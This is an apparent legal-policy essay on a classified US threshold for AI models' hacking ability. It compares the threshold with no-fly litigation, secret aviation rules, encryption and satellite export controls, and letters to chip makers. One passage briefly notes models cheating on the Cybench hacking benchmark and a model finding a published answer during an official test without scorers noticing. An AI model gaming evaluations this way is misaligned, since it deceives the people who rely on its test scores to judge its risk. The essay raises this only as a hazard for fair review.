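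Few people have used the new procedure. In the period GAO studied, nine people asked for more information. By the end of that period, officials had moved one of them to a less restrictive list, and the other eight cases were still open. One person appealed to the head of the agency, who left the listing in place.

Four of the Oregon plaintiffs stayed on the list and argued that the summaries were inadequate. They wanted all the reasons, the underlying evidence and a hearing where they could question witnesses. In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the Constitution didn't require all of this when national security was at stake. It also rejected their claim that the no-fly criteria were too vague to follow. The judges considered only whether the criteria were reasonably clear when applied to what the government said these four had done, and concluded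 that they were.

The ruling offers limited support for a classified threshold, which developers could not read. By 2019 the plaintiffs could read the no-fly criteria, and the court was deciding whether the wording was clear enough.

In *Elhady v. Kable* (2021), another appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, considered a complaint from a group of American citizens who could still fly but said the wider watchlist had led to long searches and detentions at airports and borders. A trial judge had agreed that they deserved a better process. The appeals court reversed him because it did not think such delays took away a liberty the Constitution protects. This may be the most discouraging of these rulings for AI developers, because a court could easily regard the review and staged release of a covered model as a delay rather than a ban.

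The Supreme Court considered the no-fly list in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, said FBI agents had offered to take him off the list if he would inform on members of his mosque in Portland. He refused, and later sued. The government removed him from the list in 2016 without explanation and argued that this ended the case. It promised not to relist him based on the information it then had. The justices unanimously ruled that the case could continue, because the government had not shown that it wouldn't list him again for doing the same things. Two justices added that the government might be able to show this without disclosing classified information.

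The changes since then have been administrative. In March 2025 GAO made 24 recommendations to the agencies, including an annual review of Americans nominated through the National Counterterrorism Center and time limits for answering complaints. By August the agencies had carried out one of the 24. A bill in the current House of Representatives, available on BillSponsor, would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to consult the FBI or the Center when a correction has not taken effect within 30 days of a request, but the passage on delays sets no deadline for making the correction.

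### Removal after a lawsuit

Officials also removed other plaintiffs from the No Fly List during their lawsuits, as they had Fikre. Four months after Brown's ruling, the government told seven of the thirteen plaintiffs in that case that they were not on the list. In a New York case, *Tanvir*, several Muslim men said that agents had put them on the list for refusing to become informants. In June 2015, days before an important hearing, they learned that they could fly again. The Supreme Court later let them seek damages from the agents personally, but lower courts then found the agents immune.

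Critics suspect that officials remove people from the list to avoid losing in court. GAO describes an informal policy that could lead to removals after lawsuits without that motive. When the screening centre learns that someone who has already complained is also suing, it asks the agencies involved for any new information within ten days, and it may then find that the person no longer belongs on the list. GAO found no overall time limit for ordinary complaints, so someone who can afford a lawyer may get a quicker review than someone with the same evidence who only files a complaint.

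Under either explanation, the government tends to drop its weakest listings before a judge can rule on them, so courts are left to rule on the cases in which it has the most evidence. Officials had reviewed the files of the four *Kashem* plaintiffs again and chosen to keep them on the list, so it isn't surprising that the criteria looked clear when applied to them. Someone with a much weaker connection to terrorism might have had a better argument that the criteria were vague, but officials might also have removed that person before the appeal.

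AI developers could be in the same position. Because Commerce lifted the June export controls on Anthropic before any court ruled on them, the next company to get such a letter will have no ruling to rely on. *Fikre* helps a little, because officials who withdrew a designation after a developer sued over it would have to show that they were unlikely to repeat it. The developer would still need a legal basis for its claim, since the order creates no enforceable right.

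### How an AI developer's position differs

The watchlist had more than a million people on it, about 6,000 of them Americans, when the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviewed it, according to Just Security's *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul* (January 2025). Its size causes many of its errors. State Department staff did not call the FBI about Ibrahim because they had too many other cases. Only a few companies build models that might cross a cyber threshold, so the NSA can check each result carefully and discuss it with the developer. However, auditors who could find a pattern in 216 investigations would struggle to find one in a dozen models.

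Large developers also have far more money than Ibrahim, who depended on lawyers who worked for years without pay. They can hire the best lawyers in Washington, and their executives can call the officials responsible. Small developers can do neither. But a developer of any size may replace a model within months, so even a lawsuit much faster than Ibrahim's would probably end after the model had stopped mattering.

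The biggest difference is probably that a developer can run its own hacking tests and compare its model with others, whereas a traveller can't measure whether she meets the standard for reasonable suspicion. If the model did badly on every test the developer could run but the NSA said it was covered, the developer would have good reason to suspect a mistake.

The developer might still be unable to find the mistake. Dreadnode could catch models cheating on the Cybench hacking test only because that test was public. If a model found a published answer during the NSA's test and the scorers didn't notice, the developer would see only a surprisingly high result. This resembles Ibrahim's problem, because the decisive mistake would be in a record that looked normal to its reviewers.

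An unclassified summary could help in such a case. If the NSA told a developer that its model had broken into a certain kind of system without human help, the developer could try to reproduce the result without seeing the tasks. If it failed, it would have specific evidence to show officials. A statement that the model had "advanced cyber capabilities" would be too vague to test, and would help the developer about as little as the letter Ibrahim received helped her.

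A mistaken no-fly listing usually harms the person listed more than a mistaken finding under an AI threshold harms the developer. Ibrahim was arrested, and she lost the chance to visit a sick friend and to work in the country where she had trained. A developer loses sales and perhaps its lead over a competitor. Those losses are serious, but money can mostly repair them. Customers also lose, especially those who would have used the model to defend their networks.

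A wrong decision *not* to list could do much more harm in both systems, and complaints don't help correct it. In 2009 auditors found suspects the FBI should have nominated but hadn't, and those suspects had no reason to complain. If the NSA's test missed a dangerous ability, the developer would have little commercial reason to report it, even if it knew. Outside researchers might notice the ability after the model's release, but without the threshold or the score they could not tell whether the NSA had missed it or had found it and judged it acceptable.

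## Whether courts enforce or review rules that were never published

A developer that couldn't get officials to correct a finding might ask a court to refuse to enforce a threshold the developer had never been able to read, or to read the threshold and check whether officials had applied it properly. In the 2000s, airline passengers brought similar complaints to a European court and an American one. The European court refused to enforce a secret rule, even though it had not found out exactly what the rule contained. The American court read a secret rule in private and upheld it.

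### Two passengers and two secret rules

In September 2005, security staff at Vienna airport stopped Gottfried Heinrich for carrying tennis racquets in his cabin baggage. He boarded with them anyway, and staff ordered him off the plane. The European Union had published a list of banned items in 2002 that included "baseball clubs or similar instruments". The European Commission, the EU's executive, later adopted more detailed security measures in a secret annex. The Austrian authorities relied on both documents, and an Austrian tribunal asked the EU's highest court whether the unpublished annex could bind a passenger.

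In *Gottfried Heinrich* (2009), the European Court of Justice held that an unpublished regulation could not be enforced against individuals. Under the EU treaty, a regulation takes effect only after the EU has published it in its Official Journal. The court also relied on the principle of legal certainty, that people must be able to "ascertain unequivocally what their rights and obligations are". It applied the same principle to national rules that carry out EU law, because people who can't see the underlying EU rule can't ask a court whether their government has followed it.

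The judges never established what the annex contained. The Commission had written in a published preamble that passengers needed a public list of banned items, which implied that the secret annex had changed the existing list. That was enough for the court to rule that any duties the annex placed on passengers were unenforceable. Austria, Poland and the United Kingdom asked the court to keep the measures in force until the Commission could replace them, but the court refused.

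The ruling still left a good deal of secrecy in place. It didn't affect the duties that EU law placed on governments, and the court did not object to published legislation that let the Commission hide certain things, including "performance criteria and acceptance tests for equipment". The Commission lost because it had no legal basis for hiding a list of banned items, as it more or less admitted at the hearing. An AI benchmark looks more like an acceptance test than a list of banned items, so even a judge who followed *Heinrich* might let a government hide the benchmark's tasks.

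The American case began on 4 July 2002, when John Gilmore tried to fly from Oakland to the Washington area without showing identification. A Southwest Airlines clerk thought a federal security rule required identification, but a supervisor told him this was the airline's own policy. Gilmore then went to San Francisco and tried United Airlines, where a security chief said he could fly without identification if he accepted a more thorough search. Another employee told him that the rule was in government security directives, which could change every week and which staff could not show him. He refused the search, went home and sued.

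The Transportation Security Administration treated the directive as "sensitive security information", a label that is separate from classification but also prevents airlines from disclosing it. At first the government would not confirm that the directive existed. After the appeal hearing, the Ninth Circuit ordered officials to hand it over under seal, and the judges reviewed it ex parte, meaning without Gilmore or his lawyers.

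Gilmore argued that a law he had never seen was too vague to be constitutional. In *Gilmore v. Gonzales*, Judge Richard Paez (2006) replied that the precedent Gilmore relied on concerned a criminal statute, whereas the identification rule only kept people off planes. Gilmore also had "actual notice", because airline staff and a sign had told him how to comply. Paez added that the directive set clear standards and applied to every passenger, so it did not leave staff free to single people out.

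Paez was generous in finding that Gilmore had notice, since the airline employees had contradicted one another. But Gilmore learned that he could board if he showed identification or accepted a search. If the NSA told a developer that its model was covered, the developer would know the result but not what it could change to get a different one. If officials had given it the framework, it would at least know how to go through the review.

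A judge could also read an AI threshold in private, which would be better than no review. Paez and his colleagues confirmed that the directive existed and matched what airline staff had told Gilmore. But anyone can understand an identification rule, whereas a judge would need technical help to decide whether a benchmark score reflects hacking ability, and only the government could provide that help in an ex parte review.

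### The American duty to publish, and its exceptions

American law's version of the principle in *Heinrich* goes back to a Supreme Court hearing in December 1934. In *Panama Refining*, Texas oil companies challenged President Franklin Roosevelt's controls on industry. The Office of the Federal Register (2006), in its seventieth-anniversary history, recounts that the justices spent much of the hearing questioning the government's lawyer about charges brought against the companies under a provision that technically did not exist at the time. Agencies were issuing so many orders that even senior officials couldn't keep track of them.

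Congress passed the Federal Register Act the following July. It required agencies to file documents with general legal effect, which weren't valid against anyone until filed. According to *Federal Register Act* by ACUS, the federal body that studies administrative procedure, many of the bill's sponsors wanted to end what they called "the twilight zone of government regulations". They were mainly worried about disorder. Officials in 1934 weren't trying to hide the oil rules, and the duty to publish is much weaker when officials hide a rule on purpose.

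Publishing a rule helps the government enforce it. In 1947 the Supreme Court held that a rule in the Federal Register binds even people who have never read it. Seven years later the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce an unpublished rule against someone who knew about it. Congress has since relaxed that position in the Freedom of Information Act, which lets an agency enforce a rule it should have published against a person who had "actual and timely notice" of it, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Freedom of Information Act* (2011).

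The large AI companies that attended the White House briefing in August would therefore find it hard to complain that the framework was unpublished. They may still lack notice of the threshold. People briefed on the meetings told Axios that a covered model was a closed one with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art". A small developer that only read about this in the news has a better argument. In ELR's *Northern Cal. Power Agency v. Morton*, a court refused to uphold a rate increase against customers who had some knowledge of the procedures behind it. The court did not think they had proper notice, because the procedures were vague and changed often, and the agency did not always follow them.

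The developer would also need to show that publication would have made a difference. The *Freedom of Information Act Guide, September 1998* (1998) notes that courts have excused an agency's failure to publish when the person complaining was not harmed by it or could not have acted differently. A developer could perhaps argue that it would have launched earlier, or trained its model on less code about hacking, if it had known the threshold, but it would have to argue this without having seen the threshold.

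Classification is the biggest obstacle for a developer challenging the enforcement of an unpublished threshold. The Freedom of Information Act's exemptions apply to its duty to publish rules as well as to requests from the public. If officials have properly classified the threshold, they have no duty under the Act to publish it, and the ban on enforcing rules that "should have been published" doesn't help the developer. The developer would have to show that the classification was improper or rely on the Constitution.

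Two other exceptions weaken the usual controls on agencies. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so it could probably use the exemption that lets agencies make rules about military functions without public comment. The exception for export control is broader. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Commerce Department's export control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to ask judges to overturn unreasonable agency decisions. Courts can still hear claims that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers.

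### Fair notice and access to the evidence

The due process principle of fair notice bars the government from punishing people under a rule whose requirements they could not have known, even when no statute requires publication. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), the D.C. Circuit accepted the Environmental Protection Agency's reading of a rule on disposing of toxic chemicals but cancelled a $25,000 fine, because General Electric could not have worked out that reading from the rule.

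The agency could apply its interpretation from then on, so fair notice protected the company from a penalty but not from having to follow the rule. An AI developer would have a strong defence if officials fined it for releasing a model above a threshold they had refused to disclose. Its case would be much weaker if they only told it that its next model was covered and asked for 30 days to test that model.

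The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S.* (2014) is probably more useful to a developer in that position. Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, bought several wind-farm projects near a US naval installation. CFIUS, a group of federal agencies that screens foreign investments for security risks, restricted Ralls's access to the sites, and the president then ordered the company to sell the projects. The court ruled that the president had deprived Ralls of its property without due process.

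According to the National Law Review, the court required the government, at a minimum, to tell the company what it had decided, show it the unclassified information behind the decision and let it respond. Officials can withhold classified evidence, and the president does not have to explain his thinking on sensitive matters. A developer could use *Ralls* to ask for the unclassified part of the NSA's file. But if the NSA had classified the tasks, the score and the threshold, that part might contain little more than the developer's own emails.

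Ralls had also skipped a voluntary review. Companies can notify CFIUS before a purchase, and the government argued that Ralls had given up its protection by not doing so. The court disagreed, which should help a developer that stays out of the AI framework and later suffers for it. According to JD Supra, the ruling is narrow, partly because Ralls already owned the wind farms when the review began, whereas most companies file before they buy. A developer, like Ralls, already owns its property before any government review. It is less clear that a delayed launch takes that property, since the developer would still own the model and could sell it later.

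The court also let Ralls challenge the CFIUS order, even though the president's order had replaced it after only 57 days. Judges normally dismiss a claim once the disputed action is over, but they heard this one because CFIUS might do the same to Ralls again. As a rule of thumb, they treated any action that typically lasts less than two years as too short for courts to review fully.

The June export controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. Legion LegalTech sued the government over them on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted them. A company in that position could rely on this part of *Ralls*, but it would need some reason to expect the same treatment again. Anthropic, which releases powerful models regularly, could show this more easily than a customer could.

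### Working law and the suit for the framework

Members of the public usually can't challenge the threshold, because it doesn't apply to them, but they can ask to see the rules their government uses. Agencies must make their policy statements, interpretations and staff manuals available even if nobody has requested them. Lawyers call the rules and interpretations an agency actually applies its "working law". In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975), the Supreme Court let agencies keep internal advice private so that officials could speak frankly before making a decision, but it did not let them withhold the reasoning they had adopted as the basis for a final decision.

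The doctrine can defeat a claim that a document is privileged internal advice, but an agency may still withhold its working law if the document is properly classified or another statute protects it.

A suit that the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed on 1 September over the AI framework may test these limits. The defendants are the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau. Protect Democracy wants the framework's text, the terms on which companies take part, the companies' names and the criteria for access to models. It wrote in its complaint that it was not seeking classified information, including the benchmarks and the threshold, so the threshold would stay secret even if the nonprofit won on every claim.

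Protect Democracy asked the court to hurry in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), because each new model may pass through the review before anyone outside can examine the rules. The complaint makes two claims, that the agencies failed to speed up the requests and failed to produce the records. It does not mention working law, but the lawyers could still raise that argument if the agencies claim privilege.

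The government made such a claim when it withheld the framework on 30 October. It also claimed that the document was classified and protected by another statute. Bot Mutiny reports that the framework is dated 31 July and that the statute is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That law is meant to encourage companies to share information about cyber threats, so it is an odd basis for withholding rules that officials wrote themselves.

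The claim of privilege also looks weak. A White House official told Axios in August that the framework was complete, and Nolan reported that the companies at the briefing had agreed to it. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that people defending the secrecy had cited the document's "evolving nature", but officials revise most rules eventually, so this reason would justify keeping almost any rule secret. In the same article, Samuel Hammond, who filed his own request for the framework, argued that the agencies involved have no executive privilege. That may be too sweeping, since the privilege can cover advice that an office prepares for the president, but it is hard to see how a document that officials presented to a group of companies is still confidential advice.

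A federal judge rejected a similar claim in *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013). The Obama administration had tried to withhold an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that it had already circulated within the government. The judge ordered its release and criticised the administration for governing by "secret law". If the AI framework were unclassified, the ruling would be a promising precedent for Protect Democracy.

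Much therefore depends on the classification. The order governing classification lets officials classify a document after someone has requested it, but only if they consider each document individually and a senior official takes part. Protect Democracy made its request on 7 August, four days after Axios reported the official's remark about unclassified things. If someone classified the framework after the request, the judge may want to know who did it and why. The government's letter said disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". That phrase doesn't exactly match the test for any of the three classification levels, so the judge may also ask which level applies.

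Even so, judges rarely overrule officials on whether a disclosure would harm national security. Protect Democracy would probably do better to ask about the procedure, or to argue that some of the seven pages could be released, since at least some of the sentences about deadlines and paperwork would probably not help an enemy.

The group had also asked for records identifying the framework's legal authority. Officials listed only a draft executive order, dated 24 May, which includes discussions with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. They withheld it as privileged, and courts usually protect drafts. If their search was thorough, they found no finished legal opinion about the framework. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on any of these claims by 6 November, and none seems to have followed since.

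### How far judges deferred over Anthropic

Two courts have reached different results this year on the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. In August, a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic and found the government's actions "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). The judge concluded that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

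On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. According to HSF Kramer's November summary, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different laws and partly different questions. A judge who asks why officials acted can look for evidence of a grudge, but judges are reluctant to predict security threats themselves, so the government has a large advantage when the question is whether a company poses one. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could also apply to other developers, because all of them can influence their own models.

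An NSA finding that a model is dangerous enough to count as covered would be a prediction of this kind. The California ruling suggests that a developer would have a better chance of winning by showing that officials had treated it unfairly than by arguing that they had misjudged its model. But to show that officials had been harsher with it than with a competitor, the developer would probably need to know the competitor's score.

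### What a developer could plead

Suppose the NSA finds that a small developer's model is covered, officials ask the company to hold it back, and an important customer buys from a competitor instead. The developer could sue, but the government would answer that it hadn't required anything. The order creates no enforceable rights, and participation is voluntary.

A recent Supreme Court ruling would help the government. In August the justices voted 6–3 to dismiss a suit by several states against President Trump's rules on postal ballots, according to CyberScoop's *SCOTUS tosses one of two injunctions against Trump USPS mail-in ballot rules* (2026). They found that the states had no right to sue because the disputed sections did not require anyone outside the executive branch to do anything or refrain from doing anything. Section 3 of the AI order can be read the same way, since it instructs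 only officials. The developer can show a more concrete harm than the states could because it has lost a customer, but it would have to prove that the government caused the loss.

The developer would also need to identify a decision with legal effects. Paez found the airport directive was such a decision because it imposed an obligation on passengers and airlines. A finding that a model is covered arguably imposes no obligation, unless the developer can show that refusing the review has consequences. The developer could cite the export controls on Anthropic and the government's request to OpenAI, but neither company was responding to a finding under the classified threshold.

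If a court agreed to hear the case, *Ralls* would probably give the developer its best claim. The developer could ask for the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it, and would not have to prove that the NSA was wrong. The government would reply that a delay is not a loss of property, and it could cite the Fourth Circuit's ruling on airport delays.

The developer could also argue that the NSA had misapplied its own threshold, and ask the judge to compare the score with the rule in private. The judge might catch a plain mistake, such as a score recorded against the wrong model, but would be much less likely to question the choice of tasks or how officials ran them. A developer that officials had not briefed could argue that the threshold should have been published, but it would first have to defeat the classification.

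If the government enforced the threshold with an export control letter, it could no longer argue that the system is voluntary. The developer would face penalties and could easily show harm. But the 2018 act would rule out an ordinary claim that the decision was unreasonable, and the letter would give the developer notice of what it had to do. Commerce could also justify the letter by citing the risk of foreign misuse without mentioning the threshold, and the judge might then have no reason to examine the threshold.

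Of the decisions officials might make, a developer could most easily challenge a fine for releasing a covered model, because it could argue that it had no fair notice of the threshold. Officials can avoid that argument by continuing to make requests, as they did with OpenAI, and a company that agrees to a request has little to challenge in court.

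## How companies behave when export limits are classified or undisclosed

A company that expects little help from the courts has to decide for itself how close to get to an unknown limit. The uncertainty might make it usefully careful or only lose it business. Exporters have faced both published and hidden limits for decades, sometimes on the same product.

Export limits are normally published. The Commerce Department keeps a public list of controlled items and gives each one a classification number and a reason for control, as the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Many entries set numerical performance limits, so an engineer can check a product against them. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that it would consider sales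 of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, and it stated what applicants had to demonstrate.

Officials have kept parts of the export control process secret several times. They have classified a list of technologies, withheld their reasons for refusing licences, set licence terms in closed meetings and sent private letters to individual companies.

### A classified list of critical technologies

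In 1980 the Defense Department drew up the Militarily Critical Technologies List, a catalogue of know-how, equipment and materials that it wanted to keep from the Soviet bloc. It revised the list every year but kept it secret from the public, including the researchers who worked on those technologies. It published most of the list on 15 November 1984, as Halloran (1984) reported in *U.S. Lists Technology Export Curbs*.

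The department admitted in a covering memorandum that secrecy had "hindered the utility and application" of the list and raised "unjustified fears in the academic world" about how much it covered. It hoped that publication would help "voluntary efforts" to withhold technology. The memorandum doesn't describe what any company did, but its reasoning seems sound, because people can't voluntarily protect a technology if they don't know the government considers it critical. The AI framework also relies on voluntary cooperation.

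The department still withheld the entries on cryptography and nuclear power, and its military reasons for listing each item. De Mooy wants roughly this kind of split for AI. The published items included "artificial intelligence technology", but a computer scientist can't have learned much from that entry.

The list lost its usefulness even though it was published. GAO's *Defense Technologies* (2006) found that the Defense Department's lists of critical technologies rarely informed export decisions. A later GAO audit found that the main list was out of date and that the department had stopped updating it.

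### Encryption standards that applicants could not see

In the early 1990s, companies usually needed a licence from the State Department to export software with strong encryption, which the department treated as a munition. They generally discussed their products with the NSA before applying. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, heard from both sides and published its findings in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

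Part of the system was public. Mass-market software that used certain algorithms with a 40-bit key could move to the Commerce Department's easier rules. De Mooy had limits of this kind in mind when she asked for "the bit-length equivalent for AI", but the committee could find no analytical basis for the number 40. The State Department could also change the detailed technical conditions, which it had described in a newsletter, without asking for public comment.

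Above 40 bits, companies had much less guidance. Officials usually allowed stronger encryption for banks and the foreign branches of American firms, but they had not written this practice into the regulations or specified how much stronger the encryption could be. A seller often could not find out in advance whether a foreign customer counted as American-controlled. Officials also controlled exports of products that contained no encryption but let customers add their own, although the regulations did not mention such products. When the State Department refused a licence, it sometimes could not lawfully tell the applicant why because the reasons were too highly classified, and no independent body heard appeals.

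Some companies stayed well inside the rules. One removed every cryptographic feature from a product, including features for checking users' identities, which the regulations exempted. Another was reluctant to build its software in separate modules because it feared that even a hidden connection between them might fail the review. The committee thought that small firms without export lawyers were most likely to leave encryption out altogether. It concluded that the need to "stay far away from the vague boundaries" was holding back technical progress.

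Some products were weak even though the export limit was public. Netscape knew about the 40-bit limit and offered a version of its browser over the internet that met it, along with a stronger boxed version for North America. Most Americans used the weaker one because it was easier to get. In January 1996 a student at MIT broke a 40-bit message in eight days on a single $83,000 computer. The limit had left people poorly protected, but because it was public, outsiders could show that it was too low.

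The hidden part of the process also distorted the government's figures. Officials told the committee that they approved nearly all applications, most within weeks. Companies replied that they didn't apply if preliminary talks had gone badly, and that the figures left out time spent negotiating changes. Both accounts could be true. If officials report that few AI models needed a delay, that figure will be equally hard to interpret, because developers may already have altered or postponed models during private talks.

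Several companies would speak to the committee only in confidence, because they feared that public criticism would hurt their next licence application. A few said they were fairly comfortable with the system. The committee warned against treating the silence of the rest as support.

Companies also asked for rulings in advance. The NSA would discuss a design early, but it generally would not promise a licence for a product that did not exist yet, since its real capabilities might depend on how the company built it. The committee considered this reasonable. AI developers have the same difficulty, because nobody can score a model before it is trained.

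### Bernstein, Junger and a 6,000-page book

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. Officials said he needed one for the program, a set of instructions in English and an academic paper about the method. Further letters did not settle the matter, and he sued in February 1995. Four months later the department said it did not restrict the paper after all.

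By the time Bernstein's case reached an appeals court, the Commerce Department had taken over the licensing and could refuse any export that was not "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled that this standard gave officials "boundless discretion" and that the regulations violated the right to free speech. The judges cited a Supreme Court warning that people censor themselves when an official has such power, even if the official never abuses it. The standard was public but so broad that an applicant could learn almost nothing from it. The government could publish an AI threshold in equally vague words, with much the same effect.

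According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government loosened the regulations before the rehearing. In 2003 a judge ended the suit because Bernstein no longer had standing. The government had also moved the licensing to the Commerce Department in 1996, shortly before a judge found the State Department's rules unconstitutional.

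Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption code on his course website. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing the code but would need a licence for an electronic copy. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that source code is protected speech, because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and sent the case back to the district court to consider the new regulations. Neither appeals court left a standing decision on whether the controls were constitutional. The reasoning would probably help a researcher who publishes code more than a company that sells access to a model, because the company's customers never see any code.

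Other people also used the exemption for print. Activists bought a 12-volume book containing the source code of PGP, an encryption program, took its 6,000 pages to Norway and scanned them, according to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*. One of them said "everything about this is perfectly legal".

The activists could look for gaps in the published encryption controls only because those rules were clear. The National Research Council's committee acknowledged that when regulators draw a clear line, companies tend to go right up to it and look for ways to design around it. Where the encryption limits were vague, some companies avoided anything near them. A government that is mainly worried about gaps therefore has a reason to be vague, but vagueness will also discourage products that it never meant to restrict.

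### What the encryption controls cost and achieved

The closest figure the committee had to a measured loss was $160 million in 1993, from a survey of known losses cited by the Software Publishers Association, a trade group. Other industry groups gave much larger figures, but these were estimates of revenue that companies might lose. The Business Software Alliance estimated that $6 billion to $9 billion was "at risk" in 1993. The Computer Systems Policy Project projected that companies could lose $3 billion to $6 billion in revenue from encryption products in 2000, and ten times as much from the computer systems sold with them.

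The committee could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. There is no record when a foreign customer never invites an American company to bid, and the customer may have been put off by the price rather than the controls. The National Research Council also warned that ending the controls would not by itself guarantee foreign sales. None of the figures separates the cost of hidden standards from the cost of having controls at all.

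Some companies looked abroad for development work. RSA Data Security, an American encryption firm, announced that it would help fund Chinese government scientists to develop new encryption software. The committee thought this software might be stronger than anything American firms could easily export. This one documented case doesn't establish how much development moved abroad.

Officials wanted the controls to delay the spread of strong encryption, which they accepted they could not stop. They also wanted to see what companies were building and to influence it. The National Research Council agreed that the controls had slowed the use of encryption worldwide, largely because American companies dominated the market and few foreign rivals built encryption into everyday software. The FBI thought the controls had probably slowed sales inside the United States too, where no law restricted encryption.

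The major powers made their own encryption, which American export rules could not affect. Encryption was also uncommon among Americans, so the controls can't fully explain its absence elsewhere. The hidden standards may well have added to the delay in its adoption by discouraging companies from applying for export licenses. That caution was useful to intelligence agencies, but less so to the businesses whose messages and files went unprotected.

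The government gave up most of the controls between 1998 and 2000. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* recounts that officials first relaxed the limits on 56-bit products, then announced in September 1999 that companies could export encryption of any key length to most customers after a technical review. New regulations followed in January 2000. Commerce's licensing office, BXA, published answers to exporters' questions, including when the 30-day period for a request began and what happened if a company had heard nothing when it ended.

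### Satellite operators and their licence conditions

American companies need a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to photograph the Earth from space. For years, officials from several departments set the licence conditions, such as limits on image resolution, in closed discussions. They told each licensee its own conditions but did not publish them, so a company planning its first satellite had to apply before it could learn what it would be allowed to sell.

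NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) argued that limiting American companies had largely protected national security at first, because the industry was small and they were often the only source of such images. Then foreign competitors appeared. In 2006 there were 25 American licences and about 29 foreign systems. By 2020 other countries had launched or planned more than 250 further systems. American radar satellites could not produce images finer than half a metre, while some foreign companies were selling images at 0.24 metres.

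Officials wrote that overly strict rules had "arguably" led some operators to set up their businesses overseas and may have encouraged foreign competition. They did not say how many operators went overseas. The administration wanted to deregulate, which gave it a reason to believe this explanation, but regulators rarely suggest that their own restrictions helped foreign rivals.

In 2019 the government proposed regulations that made many of the conditions public for the first time. The Pentagon was especially worried about radar satellites that could track targets on the ground. According to Breaking Defense (2020), the draft would have limited radar images to a resolution of 0.25 metres and banned companies from sending radar data outside the United States.

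Companies and others submitted 27 comments. They generally liked the openness but still thought the conditions were too strict, and they pointed out that the proposed criteria would put almost every commercial satellite in the high-risk group. Being able to see the rules let companies explain what was wrong with them. The government then worked on the final version in private, as The Space Review reported, and surprised the industry by dropping most of the conditions.

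Since 2020 the restrictions on American satellite operators have depended on what data is for sale. An operator gets only the minimum conditions if a foreign company offers much the same data. If only American companies offer it, the operator must be ready to stop collecting or selling certain images on government orders. A satellite with an entirely new ability can also receive temporary conditions, normally for one year and at most three unless the secretary of defense or state asks for longer. The government can no longer add conditions after issuing a licence, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Commerce Department Releases New Regulations to Support U.S. Leadership*.

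The time limits seem to have had some effect. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that in August 2023, about three years after the regulations came into force, NOAA lifted conditions that had kept operators of the most advanced satellites from selling their full capabilities.

The same reasoning would have counted against the June controls on Fable, if Anthropic was right that other models could write the same exploit. That reasoning is harder to apply to AI generally, because officials can measure a satellite image's resolution much more easily than they can judge whether two models are equally good at hacking.

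### Private letters to chip makers

In late August 2022 the Commerce Department sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter requiring a licence to export its most powerful AI chips to China and Russia. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. GPU Export Restrictions Hit AMD, China's Tech Giants* reported that AMD, a competitor, confirmed receiving a similar notice. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) wrote that Commerce rarely used such letters.

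The companies knew what the letters required, but their competitors, customers and investors did not. Nvidia disclosed its letter in a filing with the US financial regulator. According to the filing, quoted in Security Systems News' *Sale of top AI chips to be halted with China*, the requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip that reached performance thresholds "roughly equivalent to the A100", an existing product. OpenAI faced a similar standard this summer, when officials reportedly intervened because GPT-5.6 was "Mythos-like", but chip designers can at least measure a chip's speed against the A100's.

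McGregor (2022), in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales*, reported that Nvidia could lose up to $400 million in sales. This forecast covered one quarter, and according to Converge Digest, Nvidia expected to lose those sales only if customers refused its alternative products or the government delayed or denied licences. Nvidia also warned that it might have to move some operations out of China. Tom's Hardware expected it to steer customers towards less powerful chips.

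Commerce then made allowances for Nvidia. Supply Chain Dive reported that the company could keep sending technology to China to develop its H100 chip until March 2023 and fill orders through Hong Kong until September 2023. Michael McCaul (2022), then the senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asked Commerce for copies of all the letters. He wanted to know how officials chose the recipients and why some firms seemed to get exceptions and grace periods when others did not. A published rule would have made those questions easier to answer, because anyone could have compared the companies with its terms.

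The letters remained the only rule for about six weeks. On 7 October Commerce issued public controls on advanced chips, which Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) describes as "long-awaited". Of the four precedents, this one best supports temporary secrecy, because officials acted quickly against the companies that mattered most and then published a rule for everyone. After the June directive to Anthropic, by contrast, Commerce lifted the controls without publishing a general rule to replace them.

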